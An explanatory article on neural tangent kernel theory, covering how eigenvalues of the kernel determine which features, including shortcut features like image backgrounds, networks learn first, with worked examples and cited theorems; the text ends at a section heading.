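# Kernel theories of which features neural networks learn first and keep, and what they predict about shortcut features

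## What is the kernel regime, and what is a feature in it?

Kernel theories of neural networks describe training with a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how closely they are related. If a network is wide enough, or its output is suitably scaled, the kernel and the training data determine what the network learns and in what order. The theories took their present form when *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) identified the kernel that governs gradient descent. Researchers have since used them to study shortcut learning, in which a network classifies by a property that accompanies the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

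For example, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appeared in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. They then trained a standard image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart. After 300 passes through the training set, the network classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new images in the same mix, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. The bird's appearance is the core feature because it defines the label and keeps its relation to the label when the data change. The background is a shortcut feature because it correlates with the label only while most birds appear in front of the matching background.

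We can ask which feature such a network learns first and which it still uses at the end of training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%. Some of that early failure may come from the network favouring the more common label, since waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images. Further training raised the accuracy to 60.0%. A theory that explains the early accuracy does not necessarily explain the final accuracy.

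### From gradient descent to a kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$, where $\theta$ is the list of all its weights. A loss $\ell$ measures how far the output on each training example lies from the label; for squared error it is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Gradient descent moves the weights, step by small step, in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. With very small steps the motion is effectively continuous, at a speed set by the learning rate $\eta$:

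$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x_i)}.$$

When the weights move, so does the output on every input, including inputs outside the training set. The chain rule gives the rate:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x_i)}, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

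The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. Suppose the outputs for a duck in front of a lake and a sparrow in front of a lake depend on many of the same weights in the same direction. Then $K$ is large for that pair, and a training step that moves the output for the duck towards "waterbird" also moves the output for the sparrow towards "waterbird".

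The only approximation so far is the assumption of small steps. However, $K$ depends on the current weights, so it generally changes during training. The NTK computed from a finite network at a given moment of training is called the empirical NTK.

It would stand still if the output were a linear function of the weights. One can force this by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

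$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This model is linear in $\theta$, but it can still be a complicated function of the image $x$, because the gradient at $\theta_0$ depends on $x$ in a complicated way. The model describes the trained network only if the real network stays close to it until training ends.

### Why the kernel can stay nearly fixed

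One reason the kernel might barely change during training is that the network is wide. In a network with a single hidden layer of $n$ units, the output is a sum over the units divided by $\sqrt n$. Each weight affects the output by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, so gradient descent moves each weight by about that much. Together, the $n$ units then change the output by about $n \times 1/\sqrt n \times 1/\sqrt n$, which is of order one and enough to fit the labels. But the kernel is an average over units of terms that each change by only about $1/\sqrt n$, so it changes by no more than about $1/\sqrt n$.

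Jacot and colleagues proved a general version for fully connected networks of any depth. As the width $n$ of the hidden layers grows, the random kernel at initialization converges to a fixed limit, which depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, and the kernel stays at that limit during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the gap between the network and its linear approximation and the change in the kernel both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Their proof assumes squared error, a small enough learning rate and a limiting kernel whose eigenvalues on the training data are all positive. In their measurements, the kernel's change shrank at a rate closer to $1/n$. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10,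 a standard set of small photographs, and its outputs closely matched those of the linearized model.

Width is not the essential ingredient, however. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model behaves like its linearization if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant $\alpha$. To reach the same labels the weights then need to travel only about $1/\alpha$ as far, and over so short a distance the gradients hardly turn. For squared error their criterion is that

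$$\kappa = \|h(w_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}$$

be much smaller than one. Here $h(w_0)$ is the initial output, $y^*$ the target, $Dh$ the slope of the output in the weights and $D^2h$ its curvature. Scaling the output by $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by roughly $\alpha$.

Their analysis also shows that infinitely wide networks are not always kernel machines, though they are often described that way. Dividing the sum over $m$ hidden units by $\sqrt m$ makes large networks end up close to their linearization, while dividing by $m$ makes them approach a different infinite-width limit, in which the hidden units keep moving.

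In the kernel regime, or lazy regime, the network stays close to its linear approximation at initialization throughout training, so the kernel hardly changes. In the feature-learning regime, or rich regime, the internal features change substantially and so does the kernel, which evolves towards the target function according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues that once a wide network's learning rates and initial weights are set so that training works at all, a single degree of freedom, which he calls richness, determines where the network falls between the two regimes. Practical networks may be far from the lazy end, and Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks performed worse when pushed towards it.

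### Training as kernel regression

With a fixed kernel and squared error, the end point of training has a closed form. Let $X$ be the training inputs and $y$ their labels, and let the initial output be zero. Then the fully trained network computes

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The prediction on a new image is a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training images, with the weights chosen so that every training label comes out exactly right. This is kernel regression, a method that statisticians understood long before anyone connected it to deep networks. If the initial output is not zero, it adds a random term that vanishes on the training points.

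The fit can also be made approximate by adding ridge regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The inverse above then becomes $(K(X,X)+\delta I)^{-1}$, where $\delta$ is the strength of the penalty. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, treat the exact fit as the limit in which $\delta$ goes to zero.

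### Modes

To say which parts of a target are easy for a given kernel, one breaks the target into pieces that the kernel handles separately. These pieces are the eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, which satisfy

$$\int K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\,p(x')\,dx' = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the data. Averaging $\phi_i$ against the kernel returns the same function multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. An eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue is a mode. On a finite training set the modes are the eigenvectors of the matrix $K(X,X)$, with eigenvalues that differ only by a factor of the number of examples.

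Geometrically, each image $x$ is a point in a space with one axis for each weight of the network, located at its gradient $g(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, and the dataset forms a cloud of these points. Principal component analysis finds the direction $u_1$ along which the cloud extends furthest from the origin, in mean square, then the furthest direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The $i$-th mode is an image's coordinate along the $i$-th direction divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, or $\phi_i(x)=u_i\cdot g(x)/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared extent of the cloud in that direction. A mode has a large eigenvalue when many images have gradients with large components along the same direction.

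Jacot and colleagues computed the leading modes for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network with 10,000 units per layer. The first three eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode was almost a constant function, as expected when extent is measured from the origin rather than the centre of the cloud, so the interesting structure starts with the second mode.

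The modes depend on $p$ as well as the kernel, since $p$ appears in their definition. If the frequency with which ducks appear in front of lakes changes, so do the modes, even when the network and its initial weights stay the same.

### Modes and nameable features

The word "feature" has several uses in this literature. Lee and colleagues use it for the gradients $g(x)$. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define a feature as an eigenfunction of the NTK. People who write about feature learning usually mean the activity of hidden units, but that usage is also disputed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines hidden-layer features that evolve in the kernel regime, contrary to the usual view that hidden-layer features don't evolve there. From here on, "feature" means a property of the input that people can name, such as background colour,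 and "mode" means an eigenfunction.

The two can differ even in a simple example. Let $c=\pm1$ stand for the kind of bird and $s=\pm1$ for the background, and suppose that the kernel treats them alike: $K(x,x') = cc'+ss'$. In the bird data $c$ and $s$ agree on 95% of images, so the average of $cs$ is $0.95-0.05=0.9$. The eigenfunction equation then gives two modes, one proportional to $c+s$ with eigenvalue 1.9 and the other proportional to $c-s$ with eigenvalue 0.1. The first is nonzero only on images where bird and background agree, and the second only on the 5% where they conflict, so neither mode is "bird" or "background" alone.

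The label is an equal mix of the two modes, $c=\tfrac12(c+s)+\tfrac12(c-s)$. Gradient descent fits modes with large eigenvalues first, which is called spectral bias. A model that had fitted only the large mode would therefore be right wherever bird and background agree, and would output zero on a duck in a forest. If the background had more weight in the kernel, the large mode would weight $s more than $c$, and the model would classify the duck as a landbird. The modes mix $c$ and $s$ because the two are correlated in the training set. When the backgrounds are balanced, the average of $cs$ is zero, and $c$ and $s$ are each modes.

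Real kernels have thousands of modes, and a named feature can spread over many of them. A theorem about the order in which a network learns modes therefore applies to backgrounds only after someone has measured how the background projects onto those modes. Lim and colleagues measure this by adding up a named label's squared projections on all the modes, each weighted by the mode's eigenvalue. They call this sum the label's availability, a word that more generally means how easily a model can extract and use a feature. They also found that the label a trained network had in effect learned could differ from the one given by the shortcut alone, and they had to reconstruct the learned label by inspecting the network's predictions by hand.

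### The datasets

Four image datasets, each with two classes, recur in this work. The correlations below are the ones Lim and colleagues use, except for CelebA, where nobody set the correlation and the count comes from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut feature | Correlation in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Digit shape (0–4 or 5–9) | Colour of the digit | 95% of one class red, 5% of the other; the rest blue |
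| Patched-MNIST | Digit shape (0–4 or 5–9) | Small patch in a corner | 95% of one class patched, 5% of the other |
| Waterbirds | Appearance of the bird | Water or land background | 95% of each class on the matching background |
| CelebA | Hair colour (blond or dark) | Gender | Only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images |

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group of test images that share a label and a shortcut value. There are four such groups here. The 60.0% for the bird classifier is a worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used the same training procedure and got an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The measure is still in use, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it for Colored-MNIST, CelebA, Waterbirds and a version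 of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

The MNIST variants differ between papers. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) puts a blue square on 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones, a stronger correlation than in the table. The difference in Colored-MNIST matters more. The original version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), flips a random quarter of the labels, so digit shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data.

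In that version colour has the higher predictivity, meaning that it predicts the label more reliably in the training data, so minimizing training error favours using it. In the version in the table, the digit's shape predicts the label perfectly and colour is right only 95% of the time. If a network still relies on colour there, the label statistics alone cannot explain why, and the kernel is a candidate explanation.

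## Why are features with larger eigenvalues learned earlier?

In the kernel regime with squared error, the network's remaining error splits into one component for each mode. Gradient descent shrinks each component exponentially, at a rate proportional to the mode's eigenvalue.

### The exponential law

Let $r(x,t)=f(x,t)-y(x)$ be the residual, the error that remains on input $x$ at time $t$. For squared error, the slope of the loss in the output is the residual itself. Take the average loss over the training examples instead of the total, which only rescales $\eta$, and suppose there are so many examples that an average over them equals an average over the data distribution $p$. The labels do not move, so the residual changes at the same rate as the output:

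$$\frac{\partial r(x,t)}{\partial t} = -\eta\int K(x,x')\,r(x',t)\,p(x')\,dx'.$$

Now write the residual as a sum over modes, $r(x,t)=\sum_i r_i(t)\,\phi_i(x)$. The integral returns each eigenfunction multiplied by its eigenvalue, so

$$\sum_i \frac{dr_i}{dt}\,\phi_i(x) = -\eta\sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i(t)\,\phi_i(x).$$

The eigenfunctions are orthogonal under $p$, so the coefficients on the two sides must match one by one:

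$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-\eta\lambda_i r_i, \qquad r_i(t)=r_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}.$$

Each mode's residual evolves independently of the others. Jacot and colleagues derived this solution for infinitely wide networks and took it as a reason for early stopping, which means ending training before the fit is complete to reduce overfitting. The same law holds exactly for the training residuals on a finite training set, with the eigenvectors of $K(X,X)$ in place of the eigenfunctions.

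The rate is $\lambda_i$ because the images' gradients have a typical size of $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ along the mode's direction $u_i$ in weight space. Gradient descent moves the weights along $u_i$ at a speed proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Each unit of that movement changes the output in proportion to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ again, so the two factors multiply to $\lambda_i$.

The time needed to learn a fraction $q$ of a mode is

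$$t_q=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda_i}\ln\frac{1}{1-q},$$

or about $0.69/(\eta\lambda_i)$ for half of it and $4.6/(\eta\lambda_i)$ for 99%. A higher learning rate speeds up every mode by the same factor and leaves the order alone. It also has a ceiling, because real training takes finite steps. Each step multiplies $r_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, and the largest mode diverges if $\eta\lambda_1$ exceeds 2. A mode with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller than $\lambda_1$ therefore needs at least 350 steps or so before half of it is learned, whatever the learning rate.

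Gaps of that size are common. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) computed the NTK's eigenvalues for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a shallow network on CIFAR-10. Both kernels had a few very large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones.

The eigenvalue sets only how fast a mode is learned, while the label's projection on the mode, $c_i=\int y(x)\,\phi_i(x)\,p(x)\,dx$, determines how much there is to learn. If the initial output is zero, the residual starts at $-c_i$, so a mode with $c_i=0$ contributes nothing, however large its eigenvalue. The projection has little effect on timing. Reducing the error in a mode to a fixed size $\epsilon$ takes $\ln(|c_i|/\epsilon)/(\eta\lambda_i)$, which depends on the projection only logarithmically. A projection ten times larger adds $2.3/(\eta\lambda_i)$ to that time, while an eigenvalue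 ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units, trained on 1,000 points from a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The target function was a sum of polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 4, and the kernel's eigenvalues are smaller for the higher degrees. The network learned the three parts from lowest degree to highest, even when the higher degrees had larger coefficients.

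### A shortcut and a core feature

A small example shows what the law implies for a shortcut. Let the label be $y=\pm1$, and let $z=\pm1$ be a shortcut feature that equals $y$ in 90% of cases. The model's inputs are $3z$ and $y$, so the core feature predicts the label perfectly, but the shortcut is three times as large. The linear kernel is $K(x,x')=9zz'+yy'$, which is the NTK of a linear model with one weight for each input.

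The average of $zy$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the matrix of average products of the inputs is

$$\begin{pmatrix}9 & 2.4\\ 2.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues add up to 10 and multiply to $9-2.4^2=3.24$, which gives $\lambda_1\approx9.66$ and $\lambda_2\approx0.34$. The corresponding modes are

$$\phi_1\approx0.93z+0.09y,\qquad \phi_2\approx-1.38z+1.66y.$$

The label's projections on the fast and slow modes are about 0.83 and 0.56, so the fast mode accounts for 69% of the label's squared norm and the slow mode for 31%.

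If the model had learned all of the fast mode and none of the slow one, its output would be $0.83\,\phi_1\approx0.77z+0.07y$. The shortcut would then decide every case. The slow mode takes about 29 times as long to learn. Starting from zero output with $\eta=1$, the full solution is

$$f(t)\approx0.77\left(e^{-0.34t}-e^{-9.66t}\right)z+\left(1-0.93\,e^{-0.34t}-0.07\,e^{-9.66t}\right)y.$$

The table follows it through training. The margin is the label times the output, so a negative margin means a wrong classification.

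| Time | Weight on $z$ | Weight on $y$ | Margin where $z=y$ | Margin where $z=-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.38 |
| 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

At the start of training, the shortcut's weight grows 7.2 times as fast as the core feature's. It peaks at 0.66 rather than 0.77 because the slow mode has already begun to reduce it. Until $t\approx1.58$, the model misclassifies every example on which $z$ and $y$ conflict, so its accuracy is 90% overall and 0% in the worst group. Both accuracies then jump to 100%, even though the outputs change smoothly, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the outputs.

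Neither $z$ nor $y$ has its own learning time. The core feature gets about 7% of its final weight from the fast mode and 93% from the slow mode. The slow mode also removes the shortcut, since it adds $y$ and subtracts $z$ in a fixed proportion. In effect, it corrects predictions on the minority examples, where the two features conflict. Its magnitude is about 3.05 on these examples and 0.28 on the rest, so they account for 93% of its mean square despite being a tenth of the data.

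The bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues also improved on its worst group during training, but it stopped well short of the perfect result the example reaches. The example assumes unlimited data, unlimited training time and no ridge regularization. Ridge regularization would permanently leave some weight on $z$.

### Theorems for finite networks and finite data

The derivation assumed a fixed kernel and unlimited data. A real network's kernel changes during training and its data is finite, so showing that real networks follow the law even approximately requires a separate proof.

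Cao and colleagues proved such a result for the training set. Their network has two layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Gradient descent trains both layers on squared error, with inputs on the unit sphere and labels no larger than one in size. Consider the part of the training residual that lies in the leading modes, down to some eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $T$ steps, with high probability, its size is at most

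$$2(1-\lambda)^T\times(\text{size of the labels' part in those modes})+\epsilon.$$

The conditions concern the number of examples, the width and the step size. The number of examples must grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, and also with the number of leading modes and the inverse square of the gap between $\lambda$ and the next distinct eigenvalue. The gap matters because a finite sample easily mixes modes whose eigenvalues are close. The width must exceed some polynomial in $T$, $1/\lambda$ and $1/\epsilon$, so the guarantee requires wider networks for modes with smaller eigenvalues. The only condition on the target concerns the size of the labels. Because the guarantee covers only the leading modes, it can hold even when the network is too narrow to fit the whole training set.

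Since the bound is an upper limit on the error, it guarantees that the network learns the leading modes by a certain time, but it does not rule out that the network learns some of the small modes just as early. The bound also covers only training examples, whereas a shortcut causes errors on new ones.

Bowman and Montúfar closed both gaps for a limited period of training. They compared the residual of a finite network over the whole input distribution with an ideal residual in which every mode decays exactly as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ (they set $\eta=1$). With high probability, the mean squared difference between the two is at most $t^2\epsilon$ up to a stopping time $T$. Because the bound covers the whole residual, it limits both how far the slow modes can get ahead of the ideal decay and how far the fast modes can lag behind it. They also proved a tighter bound for the leading modes.

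Their result covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, provided the depth stays constant as the width grows. The nonlinearity must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the target must be bounded. The initial output must be zero, which they arrange by subtracting one copy of the network from an identical copy and training both. Up to logarithmic factors, a width of order $T^4/\epsilon^2$ and a number of examples of order $T^2/\epsilon^2$ are enough, where $T$ is the stopping time. For a fixed $T$, the width therefore only has to grow in proportion to the number of examples, whereas earlier analyses typically needed it to grow as a power of that number.

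The guarantee's weak point is its dependence on $T$. Learning a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes a time of about $1/\lambda$, and a longer run needs tighter control of the error. Bowman and Montúfar's guarantee that the network has learned such a mode requires a width of order $\lambda^{-8}/\epsilon^2$ and a number of examples of order $\lambda^{-6}/\epsilon^2$. If two modes have eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 29, as in the example, the slower one requires about $5\times10^{11}$ times the width and 600 million times as many examples. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the slow modes that remove a shortcut than for the fast modes that establish it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so networks may follow the law under far milder ones.

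The deviations appear smaller in a simple enough setting. In the master's thesis *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Kalvankar (2026) studies a shallow ReLU network on points of a circle, where the modes are sine and cosine waves. If the kernel stays frozen at initialization, using only $n$ examples and a width of $m$ changes its action on the low-frequency modes by amounts of order just $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt m$. This description fails once the kernel evolves, which can happen early in practice. Choraria, Dadi and colleagues (2022) note in *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* that training often violates the conditions of the lazy regime within its first few steps. The theorems therefore establish the order of learning only for networks near the kernel regime, and experiments are needed to show whether other networks follow it.

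### Learning from fewer examples

So far "earlier" has meant earlier in training, with the data fixed. Networks also need fewer examples to learn modes with large eigenvalues. This is a separate claim about networks trained to the end on datasets of different sizes.

In the two-feature example, a training set of ten examples has a 35% chance of containing no conflict between $z$ and $y$. Gradient descent from zero then converges to $0.9z+0.1y$, which fits every training label but misclassifies every new example where $z$ and $y$ conflict. Further training doesn't help because the training residual is zero. If one of the ten training examples does conflict, gradient descent from zero converges to exactly $y$, given enough time.

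For a general kernel, Canatar and colleagues calculated how much of each mode a fully trained model recovers from $P$ examples. They write $\eta_\rho$ for the eigenvalue of mode $\rho$. With $\lambda_\rho$ in its place, since $\eta$ is the learning rate here, the average recovered fraction is

$$\frac{P\lambda_\rho}{P\lambda_\rho+\kappa},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \kappa=\delta+\sum_\rho\frac{\kappa\lambda_\rho}{P\lambda_\rho+\kappa}$$

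and $\delta$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. The quantity $\kappa$ appears on both sides, so one solves for it numerically. Each term in the sum equals $\lambda_\rho$ times the fraction of mode $\rho$ that the model has not recovered. Modes that the data do not yet determine therefore act like an additional ridge penalty on all the others, even when $\delta$ is zero.

The model recovers half of a mode when the mode's eigenvalue $\lambda_\rho$ equals $\kappa/P$, most of it when the eigenvalue is well above that threshold, and little of it when the eigenvalue is well below. The threshold falls as the number of training examples $P$ grows. Without label noise, modes with larger eigenvalues have smaller relative error at every $P$, so the model learns them from fewer examples as well as earlier in training. Spectral bias therefore applies to both sample size and training time.

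The label's projections onto the kernel's modes also affect how many examples are needed, just as they affect training time. Canatar and colleagues compared telling handwritten 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the labels for 0 and 1 lay more in the leading modes, and the error on that task fell faster as examples were added.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derived the same fractions more simply and proved that, across all modes, they sum to exactly the number of training examples when there is no ridge penalty and $K(X,X)$ is invertible. For a given number of examples, one mode's fraction can therefore grow only if others shrink. Raising a mode's eigenvalue can only increase its own fraction and reduce the others.

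The rule for the sum is exact, but the formula for each share is an approximation. Canatar and colleagues derived it with the replica method, a non-rigorous averaging technique from statistical physics, and treated the modes as Gaussian variables. In the two-feature example with one training example and no ridge, the formula gives $\kappa=1.8$ and shares of 0.84 and 0.16, while a direct calculation gives 0.97 and 0.03. Both pairs add up to one. The two modes take only a few values each, so they are far from the Gaussian variables the formula assumes.

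The approximation is much better for a realistic kernel, which has many modes, and Canatar and colleagues found that it matched average test errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Misiakiewicz and Saeed later proved the corresponding formula for the test error, with explicit bounds at finite sample sizes, in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024). Their proof assumes that the leading modes don't take extreme values too often and that the combined effect of the remaining modes is nearly constant. They say these assumptions are hard to verify and that for some kernels the test error never settles near a predictable value.

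The versions in time and in sample size also differ in a way that matters for shortcuts. Training longer on unlimited data never increases the error in any mode, but training on more examples can. Simon and colleagues showed that if the target is a mode with a small enough eigenvalue, the first few examples make the test error worse than having none, because the model wrongly fits them with modes that it learns more easily.

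Training time and sample size together set the threshold that a mode's eigenvalue must exceed for the mode to be learned. Stopping gradient descent early acts much like a ridge penalty, with $\eta t$ corresponding to $P/\delta$. Using this correspondence, Simon and colleagues found two regimes for kernels whose eigenvalues fall as a power law. Early in training, the threshold is about $1/(\eta t)$, so longer training lowers it while more examples make almost no difference. Later, it levels off at the value of $\kappa/P$ without a ridge, and only more examples lower it further. A residual network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Its error curves for different training-set sizes overlapped at first and then separated, with the smaller sets levelling off sooner. A mode that corrects a shortcut must therefore have an eigenvalue above both limits, and longer training will not make up for too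 few examples that conflict with the shortcut.

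## What gives one feature a larger eigenvalue than another?

The eigenvalues depend on both the kernel and the input distribution, and this dependence is easiest to see when both are highly symmetric.

### Inputs on a circle or a sphere

If a fully connected network is infinitely wide and its inputs lie evenly around a circle, its kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Averaging $\cos k\theta$ against this kernel returns $\cos k\theta$ times a constant, and the same holds for $\sin k\theta$, so the modes are sine and cosine waves. The constant is the eigenvalue for frequency $k$, and it equals the kernel's $k$-th Fourier coefficient. High frequencies have small eigenvalues because averaging over nearby angles cancels rapid oscillations.

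*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates these eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network. For even frequencies $k$, they shrink as $1/k^2$, so frequency 10 takes about 25 times as long to learn as frequency 2. If the units have no biases (constants added to their inputs), the eigenvalues for odd frequencies from 3 upwards are zero, because a ReLU unit computes $\tfrac12(z+|z|)$ and the network can then only produce a linear function plus an even one. In the experiments, a network without biases couldn't fit training labels that followed one of these odd frequencies. Adding biases lets the network learn them.

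On a sphere, the modes are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in the input's coordinates. Their degree takes the place of frequency. Cao and colleagues proved that for a sphere whose surface has $d$ dimensions, the eigenvalue for an even degree $k$ much larger than $d$ is at least of order $k^{-(d+1)}$. For the circle, $d=1$, so this bound is again of order $1/k^2$.

Images have thousands of dimensions, so the opposite case, with $d$ much larger than $k$, matters more. The eigenvalues sum to the average of $K(x,x)$, which is a fixed number. By symmetry, the roughly $d^k/k!$ modes of degree $k$ all have the same eigenvalue, so each eigenvalue can be at most of order $k!/d^k$. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) gives the actual order as $d^{-k}$. In a thousand dimensions, a quadratic function therefore has an eigenvalue roughly a thousand times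 smaller than a linear one.

The preference for low degrees does not require perfect symmetry. Cao and colleagues also trained networks on data spread unevenly over the sphere, including one distribution with three quarters of the points on one half. The networks still learned lower degrees faster, although the spherical harmonics were no longer exactly the modes.

Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, found the same order on real images. They reduced CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to 18 principal components and scaled every image to the same length. The kernel of a ReLU network then needed fewer examples to learn random linear functions than random quadratic ones, and fewer for quadratic functions than for quartic ones. Since the functions pointed in random directions, this experiment shows the effect of degree but gives little evidence about whether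 some directions are easier to learn than others.

### Variance and degree in real images

Real images vary much more along some directions than others, and the directions with more variance are easier to learn. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula for a feature's eigenvalue that combines variance with degree. It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. The NTK of an infinitely wide fully connected network is an example.

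The formula starts from a principal component analysis of the images themselves, after subtracting the mean image. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal direction, $\gamma_i$ the variance along it, and $z_i=u_i\cdot x/\sqrt{\gamma_i}$ the image's coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance one. Each predicted mode has a label $\alpha=(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d)$, a list of whole numbers in which $\alpha_i$ is the mode's degree in $z_i$. The total degree is $|\alpha|=\sum_i\alpha_i$. The prediction is

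$$\phi_\alpha(x)\approx\prod_i h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),\qquad \lambda_\alpha\approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$, scaled to have mean square one under a Gaussian distribution. The first three are $h_0=1$, $h_1=z$ and $h_2=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. The numbers $c_\ell$ come from expanding the kernel in powers of the inner product, for inputs of typical length:

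$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell.$$

Karkada and colleagues call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. An ansatz is an informed guess at the form of a solution.

The reasoning behind it uses the geometric picture of a mode, in which the eigenvalue is the mean squared extent of a cloud of points. The degree-$\ell$ term of the expansion contributes products of $\ell$ coordinates. If two coordinates are independent, with variances $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, their product has a mean square of $\gamma_1\gamma_2$, which is why the variances multiply. If each term is much smaller than the one before, the largest mode is nearly constant and the linear functions come next. The square of a coordinate overlaps with the constant, and removing the overlap leaves $z^2-1$, the second Hermite polynomial.

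Karkada and colleagues proved the ansatz for Gaussian data in the limit where the coefficients $c_\ell$ shrink very fast. Rizzi and colleagues proved the eigenvalue formula for polynomial kernels on Gaussian data, in the limit where the variance spreads over more and more directions.

Take an example with two directions, where $\gamma_1=1$, $\gamma_2=0.1$, $c_1=0.5$ and $c_2=0.1$. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives these eigenvalues:

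| Mode | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$, linear in the strong direction | $0.5\times1=0.5$ | 1 |
| $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$, quadratic in the strong direction | $0.1\times1^2=0.1$ | 5 |
| $z_2$, linear in the weak direction | $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ | 10 |
| $z_1z_2$, the product of both | $0.1\times1\times0.1=0.01$ | 50 |
| $(z_2^2-1)/\sqrt2$, quadratic in the weak direction | $0.1\times0.1^2=0.001$ | 500 |

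The quadratic function of the strong direction has a larger eigenvalue than the linear function of the weak one. In general, this happens whenever $c_2\gamma_1^2>c_1\gamma_2$. Simplicity for these kernels therefore has at least two parts, high input variance and low polynomial degree, and a function can make up for a lack of one with the other.

The same trade-off affects how many examples a kernel needs. Suppose the variance of the $j$-th direction falls as $j^{-1/4}$ and the target depends mostly on the leading directions. Rizzi and colleagues showed that kernel regression can then learn the target's quadratic part from about $d^{1.5}$ examples, compared with $d^2$ when all directions have equal variance. For $d=3{,}000$, that is about 55 times fewer examples, ignoring constant factors.

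### How well the formula works

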